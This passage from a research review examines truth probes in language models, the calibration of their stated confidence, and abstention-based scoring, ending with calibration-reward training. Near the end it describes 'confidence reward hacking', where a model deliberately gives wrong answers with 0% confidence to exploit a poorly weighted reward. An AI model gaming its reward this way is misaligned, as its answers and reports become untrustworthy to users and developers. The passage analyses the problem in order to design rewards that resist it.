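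At the best of five layers, the probe classified 71% of sentences correctly for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would score 50%. For Llama, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. When Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT a few labelled examples and had it judge the sentences itself, it got only about 54% right. A probe trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, also scored 54%, which suggests that the wording of the sentences did not reveal which ones were true.

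The probe's outputs also differed greatly from the probabilities of the sentences, as some of Azaria and Mitchell's examples for OPT show:

| Sentence | True? | Probability of the sentence | Probe's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Earth is flat | No | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| The world is round and rotates | Yes | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.62 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketball player | Yes | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.99 |
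| Kevin Durant is a baseball player | No | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | Yes | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.05 |

OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of the true sentence below it, but the probe ranked the two correctly. The probe did less well on the last row, which contains "basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that OPT had not learned the word. The probe rated the sentence almost certainly false, although a reader who didn't know the word should have been unsure.

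### A method without labels

Researchers can only label a claim true or false if people have already settled it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) avoided labels by relying on the logical rule that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". A probe gives each one a probability, and training minimises the average of

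$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term, the consistency condition, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term gets smaller as one of the two probabilities approaches zero. Before training, the researchers subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and did the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word was there. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so they scored the probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

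Across ten datasets and five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after a correction for favouring one answer, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still carried information that the answers no longer showed.

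However, the method can't measure degrees of confidence. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the second term of the loss pushes the probe's probabilities towards 0 and 1 however confident the model is. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training favours extreme probabilities even for a claim about a fair coin, where both answers should get 0.5.

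### What happens under negation

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the accuracy of the label-trained probes across three layers.

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original sentences | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences, with no negated sentences in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
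| Negated sentences, after training on negated sentences from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

In the last row, the probes still did little better than chance, even though the training data also included the original, unnegated version of every test sentence.

Accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probes must have learned something that tends to point the wrong way when a sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest a feature that could do this, the closeness of the association between two names:

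| Sentence | True? | Closely associated names? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | No | No |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | No |

A probe that detected only this association would be right about the first two sentences and wrong about the other two.

Contrast-consistent search did no better. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was only 50–57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score when one keeps the better of two labellings. In two of the three layers, the probe gave nearly every ordinary sentence a probability close to 1 and nearly every negated one a probability close to 0. It had learned to detect negation, which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent. Detecting negation satisfies the consistency condition almost perfectly.

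A better way of preparing the activations might fix that particular failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that many features besides truth are consistent. For any property $P$ that a claim $x$ might have,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

Let $P$ be "most people believe it". A probe could then give $x$ the probability that it is both true and widely believed, and give the negation the rest. The two outputs would always add up to 1, but the probe would give a little-known truth a probability near 0, as if it were false. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, contrast-consistent search tends to pick up the most prominent remaining difference, which need not be knowledge.

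Labels don't remove this problem, because researchers need settled, unambiguous claims to label. Among such claims, the true ones are nearly the same ones that are easy to verify online or appear in textbooks. An unsettled or obscure claim can be true without having either property, and a truth signal would be most useful for claims like these.

### Changing the activations

Marks and Tegmark responded to the failures on negated statements by building simpler and more varied datasets. These covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, with negated and combined versions of some of the statements. They also made a control set of 10,000 texts that stated no facts, each ending in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on this set learns only to distinguish probable text from improbable text, so its accuracy on factual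 statements shows how well probability alone separates true ones from false ones.

The larger Llama 2 models represented truth more uniformly across types of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "$x$ is larger than $y$" separated in one direction, and statements with "smaller" separated in the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

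To find where a model uses information about truth, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another. Both prompts contained labelled examples, then a final statement for the model to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". The statement was "The city of Toronto is in Canada" in the first prompt and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" in the second. They saved the activations from the Toronto prompt, then ran the Chicago prompt repeatedly, each time replacing the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones. They measured how far each replacement shifted the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

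Replacing activations had large effects in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. The activations at the end of the statement come after the model has processed the whole claim but before it answers, so Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that they represent whether the claim is true.

Swapping all the activations at a point could also carry over other information, such as the name "Toronto". Marks and Tegmark therefore moved the activations only along the direction that a probe had found. They report that this made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions computed from the difference between the two averages, as in the example with two numbers, affected the answers more than directions from ordinary probe training.

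This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the direction affects the model's output. But the prompt asked the model to judge whether a statement was true, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model also uses the direction when it writes an essay or gives advice.

### Probing every layer

Whether a probe detects truth or something else can depend on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four post-trained Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. But on the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked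 nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) had explained failures under negation by proposing two directions. One separates true from false in the same way whether or not a sentence contains "not", while the other reverses when it does. Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between these directions changes across the model's layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction accounted for more. Earlier layers seem to represent which names go together, and the effect of "not" seems to be added later.

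This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they tested layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where the stable direction should have dominated. They used more varied sentences, an older model, and small neural networks instead of linear probes, and any of these differences might matter.

The signal was also harder to find when the model had to calculate whether a statement was true. It appeared only in later layers for equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes trained on simple facts transferred much less well as the number of steps increased. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the directions the probes found, and could improve transfer between factual tasks. So part of the signal may depend on whether the prompt asks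 about truth.

Other recent results, as Poulis and colleagues summarise them, are similarly mixed. Bao and colleagues (2025) found that probes transferred well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to broad question sets such as TriviaQA. Ying and colleagues (2026) found that transfer depends on whether a statement's truth is a matter of observation, logic or fiction. Liu and colleagues (2024) got better transfer by training on more than 40 datasets, which suggests that narrow training data, rather than the models, causes some of the failures.

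*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained probes on original statements and tested them on altered versions. It measured how unusual each statement was by how poorly the model predicted it, and concluded that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. If so, a true claim could look false to a probe because its form is unusual, much as "basketeer" did.

### Sorting claims and grading them

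A probe that perfectly separates true sentences from false ones may still give doubtful claims meaningless probabilities, partly because its training data contain so few of them. For example, Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that their models were very likely to understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

If a linear probe separates the two groups completely, its log loss keeps falling as its weights grow. A sentence with a score of 1 gets an output of 0.73, but multiplying every weight by five changes the output to 0.993. The order of the sentences stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. So how extreme the outputs are depends on when the researchers stop training and whether they penalise large weights, not on how confident the model is.

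Azaria and Mitchell's probes were poorly calibrated on 245 sentences that OPT had written. About half of the sentences were true, but the probes classified roughly 70% as true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off than 0.5 and tested it on the rest. For the best layer, the cut-off averaged 0.88, and accuracy rose from 64% to 71%. A calibrated probe would do best with a cut-off of 0.5, since any sentence above that would be more likely true than false. The result therefore suggests that sentences with outputs between 0.5 and 0.88 were false more often than true.

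Rescaling the outputs can correct such errors if the new claims resemble those used to fit the rescaling. Many uses of probes don't require calibration. *LUMOS* (2026) applies Azaria and Mitchell's method to multiple-choice questions by scoring all four options and picking the one with the highest score. This would select the right answer even if it scored 0.02 and the others scored 0.01 each.

Some evidence suggests that activations carry a graded signal. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that probes are often better calibrated than a model's outputs when those outputs are uncertain. The extra information about confidence that Kumaran and colleagues decoded from activations also supports this. Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that putting a premise before a claim can shift a probe's assessment of the claim. A credence should respond to evidence like this,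 but it should also move by the right amount. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to sorting every statement into true or false and propose probes with more than two categories.

A perfectly calibrated probe would still not show that the model has calibrated credences. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle predicts a rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he believes the opposite. Training penalises the probe for inaccurate probabilities, so it may likewise turn information in the model's activations into a good estimate that the model itself never makes.

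### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is more like a belief the more fully it meets each of four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy applies to claims the model has had a good chance to learn. If the state is meant to be a credence, it should do well on a proper loss such as the Brier score, which is a stronger standard than falling on the right side of 0.5. The probes meet the weaker standard for simple facts, almost perfectly for cities, but Azaria and Mitchell's cut-offs are evidence that they don't meet the stronger one. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest testing claims that no one could reasonably be confident about, such as the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A probe trained only on clear cases could fail this test by giving 0.95 to both "even" and "odd".

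Such a pair of answers would also violate coherence, which requires credences to obey the laws of probability and stay the same when someone rewords a claim. The 2023 probes failed badly on negation, while later probes at suitable layers succeeded. Poulis and colleagues' probes also did very well on statements that joined two facts with "and". But sorting these statements into true and false is easier than assigning them coherent credences. A model with a credence of 0.7 in each of two independent claims should have a credence of 0.49 in both being true. An AUROC computed on clearly true and clearly false statements can't show whether the activations follow this rule.

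The evidence is weakest for uniformity, the requirement that one decoding method work across subjects. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sometimes differs between statements and their negations, which Herrmann and Levinstein took as weak evidence against uniformity. The differences Poulis and colleagues found between facts and arithmetic are further evidence against it. Uniformity seems to improve with larger models and more varied training data. Herrmann and Levinstein would also accept a more complicated method, such as one that uses later layers when sentences are more complex, if it worked across many subjects.

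The use requirement is that the model relies on the state as a person relies on a belief. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are good evidence of this for true-or-false verdicts. Showing the same for advice would require tests like Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example. They note that such tests are hard to design because nobody fully understands how a model decides what to output. If the state represents a credence, a small change to it should also have a smaller effect than a large one, for instance by making the model hedge before it reverses its verdict.

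On present evidence, then, models have something fairly belief-like about simple facts. The case that it comes in well-behaved degrees is much weaker.

### Facts and the word "belief"

Keeling and Street are also cautious. They think researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences, because credences could explain abilities such as finding a route through an environment described in text. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities.

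They accept that the success of probes shows that activations contain information about truth, but object that the underlying state might not be a belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims, a probe could predict truth from those. They also object that a state that marks claims as true or false need not come in degrees. Marks and Tegmark's interventions weaken the first objection, since a change in what a model believes would explain a changed verdict more naturally than a change in what it wants, but the interventions don't address whether the state comes in degrees.

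Keeling and Street also argue that the usual measurements may not track credences even if models have them. Suppose someone asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Absolutely" 0.10, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12 and unrelated words 0.08. Three ways of turning these numbers into a credence give three results:

| Rule | Credence |
| --- | --- |
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.60 |
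| Add up all the words that mean "yes" | 0.70 |
| Divide that total by the total for all words that mean "yes" or "no" | 0.875 |

The first rule doesn't count "Absolutely". The second counts unrelated words against the claim. The third leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and it isn't clear how to combine a 12% chance of saying "Probably" with a 70% chance of saying yes. Rewording the question can also change the numbers.

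None of these numbers is exactly a credence, but if all three tended to rise and fall with an internal state that guided the model's answers, each would be evidence about that state. Keeling and Street object that nobody has explained why the numbers should vary with such a state, and they make the same objection about the frequencies of repeated answers.

Experiments could settle much of this dispute by testing whether a direction still predicts truth on obscure claims, whether claims with a rescaled output of 0.3 are true about 30% of the time, and whether changing the direction changes the model's advice. They would not settle disagreements about what counts as a belief. Shanahan suggests we ordinarily assume that only creatures that can act and find things out have beliefs, and someone who holds that view could accept all the findings and still deny that the model has beliefs.

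Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity because a single representation is more useful to people studying the model, so this requirement is also partly about how to use the word "belief". Suppose a model graded the truth of geographical claims along one direction and arithmetical claims along another, and used both well. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief. Someone else might say that it has beliefs and stores them in two places. Both sides would expect the same results from every experiment.

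## Are the probabilities that models report accurate?

Chatbot users can't see the model's activations, but they can ask how sure it is, and it may reply "about 70%". How much they should trust that number depends on what training rewarded the model for writing.

### A stated percentage is predicted text

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 passages in which someone answers a question and adds how sure they are. The stated confidence is "90%" in 800 passages and "50%" in the other 200, and 600 of the answers are right. If nothing else distinguishes the passages, the log loss is lowest when the model gives "90%" a probability of 0.8 and "50%" a probability of 0.2. These probabilities would be the same if a different number of answers were right.

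In the earlier bridge example, the next word depended on whether a rumour was true, so the log loss pushed the model's probability towards the truth. Here the next word is a person's stated confidence in their own answer. If people who write "90%" are right only 65% of the time, training teaches a base model to reproduce the "90%" rather than correct it.

Even if writers were perfectly calibrated, a model that copied their confidence would be poorly calibrated, because their confidence matches their own accuracy rather than the model's. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied people's confidence, it would be overconfident about arithmetic and underconfident about computer security.

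Further training therefore has to connect the probability a model states to how often its answers are correct. Developers need questions with known answers, the model's attempts at them, and a loss or reward that compares the stated probabilities with the results.

Base models are bad at stating their confidence as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six of them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They asked about each of the four options separately, and measured confidence both by the probability of the token "true" and by the percentage the model wrote.

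| Base model | Calibration error, "true" | Calibration error, written percentage | Brier score, "true" | Brier score, written percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

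The written percentages were worse in every model. But the low calibration errors for "true" don't show that a model could tell right options from wrong ones. Only one option in four is right, so a forecaster who said 25% every time would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.19. Gemma 3 4B, whose calibration was near-perfect, did about as well as that forecaster.

Qwen3 30B's probabilities for "true" had a Brier score of 0.14, clearly better than always saying 25%, while its written percentages scored 0.34, which is far worse. The model had useful information about which options were right, but its written percentages reflected it poorly.

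### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Reading off the probability a model assigns to "true" became a standard method after Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic used it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters.

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters. Each answer was then a single token, so probability wasn't split among different wordings of the same answer. The models were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a model trained on popular text might be confidently wrong. Listing the right answer next to the misconception seems to help a good deal.

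A model choosing from a list, however, only has to find the best option. Kadavath and colleagues wanted to know whether it could judge each option independently, so they replaced the last one with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't fix this. The models did much better when asked about one proposed answer at a time, with "True" and "False" as the choices. The largest model was then well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

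The researchers then had models judge their own answers, which was harder. With no examples in the prompt, the probability of "True", which they call P(True), mostly stayed near 50% and was badly calibrated. Solved examples improved the calibration. On questions with short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts also helped. For a question about the third president of the United States, the list contained Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model had to judge whether Monroe was correct. The list shows the model how its answers vary, which it would otherwise have to estimate.

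P(True) is about a particular claim. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before seeing any proposed answer. They generated 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They added an output to the network and trained the whole network with the log loss.

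The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model predicted its own success after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the last word of a passage, and GSM8K is the set of school maths problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
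| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The trivia-trained model was very good at separating the sums it could do from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, which rescaling could largely fix. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%, and it was also poor at separating the items it could answer from those it couldn't. A version trained on more tasks scored better on GSM8K, which neither version had been trained on, but it was overconfident, whereas the trivia-trained model was mostly underconfident.

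A high P(IK) doesn't always mean that a model knows the answer. Owain Evans suggested the request "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". About three quarters of the integers in that range are composite, so a model that picked any of them at random would appear to have a P(IK) of about 0.75.

A model could also learn only which questions are hard for everybody, and nothing about its own abilities. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's, so part of the estimate was specific to the model.

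### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as text. They generated arithmetic problems, grouped them by operation and number of digits, and recorded GPT-3's answers. They then labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that group. For example, if GPT-3 got 30% of a group right, they labelled every answer in that group "30%". They used the resulting 10,000 examples for ordinary fine-tuning with the log loss, so GPT-3 was still learning to predict text, but the text now stated its own accuracy.

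The labels are crude. The researchers note that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 performs poorly on most two-digit multiplication. A model could also predict these labels well by recognising which types of sum are hard, without assessing the particular answer.

The training examples used only addition and subtraction, on which the model's median accuracy was 21%. The researchers tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. Its median accuracy on the questions with several right answers was 65%. The table gives Brier scores.

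| Measure of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

On the questions with several right answers, the stated percentages were much more accurate than either the probability of the answer's tokens or the probability of "True". The probability of the answer's tokens is a worse measure when a question has many acceptable answers, because the probability is split among them. The probability of "True" doesn't have this problem, and the researchers think it did worse because that version of the model overfitted to its training sums. The stated percentages were still too low, because the model had learned from sums that it usually got wrong.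 On multiplication and division, they were no more accurate than repeating one number chosen from the training set. What GPT-3 learned therefore carried over to new questions, but not reliably.

The trained model also seemed to write a percentage such as "96%" only if that exact number had appeared in its training labels, so it may not have been able to use the whole scale.

Lin and colleagues report that the size of the numbers in a sum didn't explain GPT-3's stated confidence, and that the model wasn't merely converting its token probabilities into words. About 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 10,000. 50 examples can hardly teach a model which sums it gets wrong, which suggests that GPT-3 already contained much of this information.

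### What happened to GPT-4 and its successors

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next token and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning and less so afterward.

GPT-4's probabilities were still much more accurate than those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares the two on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

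Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same effect of post-training in newer open models and separated it from the effect of the chat format. They measured the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters on MMLU. The average calibration error was 0.06 for base models, 0.19 for post-trained models without the chat format, and 0.22 with it. Average accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points over the same steps, but the models also became much more overconfident, and most of this overconfidence remained without the chat format. Nakkiran and colleagues had found that semantic calibration was also worse after preference training.

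Some miscalibration is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that one of their models looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports comparable results for GPT-4o, whose raw confidence was exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions. After recalibration, its calibration error was at most 4.8% on every test. Recalibration can't tell apart questions that all received 1.0, but it can lower that number to match how often those answers are right.

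How confident a post-trained model is in an answer depends partly on whose turn of the chat the answer appears in. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how likely an answer was to be right, placing the same answer to the same question in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for written percentages, and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". Moving the answer to the user's turn improved calibration without retraining.

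The evidence for the claim hadn't changed, so this shift has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. The models may have learned how assistants talk about their own answers, as we would expect if models produce confidence ratings partly by imitating a certain kind of speaker.

### When guessing pays

A model that earns one point for each right answer and zero otherwise does best by always guessing. If each wrong answer instead loses $L$ points and abstaining scores 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$, so guessing is better than abstaining only above a confidence of $L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 3/4. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which is worse than abstaining.

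Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA to show how much the scoring matters. With no instructions about scoring, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini is better by accuracy alone, but with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −0.56 per question, against −0.05 for GPT-5-mini.

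When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it answered nearly every question, but its accuracy rose by only 6 percentage points, to 21.8%. The extra answers covered about 62% of all the questions. Roughly 9% of these answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had given without being told to guess. These figures assume that its other answers stayed about the same, but the gap is wide enough to show that the model had been declining questions it was likely to get wrong.

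### Four models and a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues ran their larger experiment on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four commercial models released in 2025. They added the scoring rule to each question, for example that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. This is equivalent to a 3-point penalty for errors, and the scores below use the penalty version. The researchers also tried the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent.

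| Model | Right, with no rule stated | Wrong, with no rule stated | Score with a 1-point penalty, unstated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty raised every model's score, and the check raised it further. Comparing two answers therefore gave the models information they had not fully used when deciding whether to give a single answer. Without a stated penalty, the check reduced accuracy in all four models, with Gemini's falling from 71% to 61%. Someone ranking models by accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% to 9%.

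The models did much worse when the penalty for errors was larger. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them with a score of zero. A negative score at 3 points means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although under the instructions answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 75%. At 9 points, both thresholds are 90%.

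Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models' estimates could be too high, or the models could fail to apply the threshold to reasonable estimates. A model trained for years on tests that reward guessing might still answer when its estimate is below the threshold. Because SimpleQA's questions were selected to be hard, the models may also look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

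Developers can build a penalty for wrong answers into training instead of stating it in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two such methods. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1 point, which trains the model to answer only when its confidence is above 50%. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. In both methods, the threshold is fixed once training ends, and the user learns only whether the model's confidence was above or below it.

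### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that states a probability lets users choose their own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason about a question, answer it, and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model earns a point for a right answer and loses the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome, which is the Brier score for a single answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

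If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals $p$, so a model scores best by reporting its confidence accurately. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model reports 60%, and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

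The two parts of the reward have to be weighted carefully. A model could make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving an absurd answer and reporting 0%. Under RLCR this earns nothing, so an honest attempt is always at least as good. If developers doubled the weight on the Brier score, an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being correct would earn $2p^2 - p$ on average. This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model would do better to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose. If the log loss replaced the Brier score at the original weight, deliberate errors would earn more than honest attempts whenever $p$ is below about 65%.

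Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking, and report that it happens in training on realistic datasets. They also worked out which rewards are safe from it. These turn out to be closely related to the abstention tests. Imagine giving a model the same question under every possible threshold $t$, and letting its stated confidence $c$ decide when it answers. It answers at every threshold below $c$, scoring 1 if right and losing $t/(1-t)$ if wrong. If each threshold has weight $w(t)$, the total scores for a right and a wrong answer are

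$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

With $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, these equal $2c - c^2$ and $-c^2$, which are the RLCR rewards. So a model trained with RLCR is in effect scored on every version of the abstention test at once, with less weight on the versions with the largest penalties for errors.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested the model on held-out questions and on six other datasets.

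| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

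When a model was trained with rewards only for right answers, its stated confidence did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR) nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

Its discrimination, or ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, improved less. The Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that wrote "62%" after every answer would score 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model no longer being far too confident about everything, and a smaller part came from better discrimination.

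The model's prompt also told it to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a number. Adding this analysis to the model trained only for right answers reduced its calibration error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward.

The calibration error of 0.21 on other datasets is still high. Some of the RLCR model's confidences were also inconsistent with each other. When it gave several different answers to a question with only one right answer, its confidences in them should have added up to at most 1. Their sum was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets. These confidences are not yet good credences by the coherence standard that Herrmann and Levinstein set for beliefs.

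In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tried to improve on this by having the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer. If the answer is right, the model loses reward when the two ratings differ, and if the answer is wrong, it loses reward for rating its reasoning highly. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested it on six datasets of other kinds of problems.

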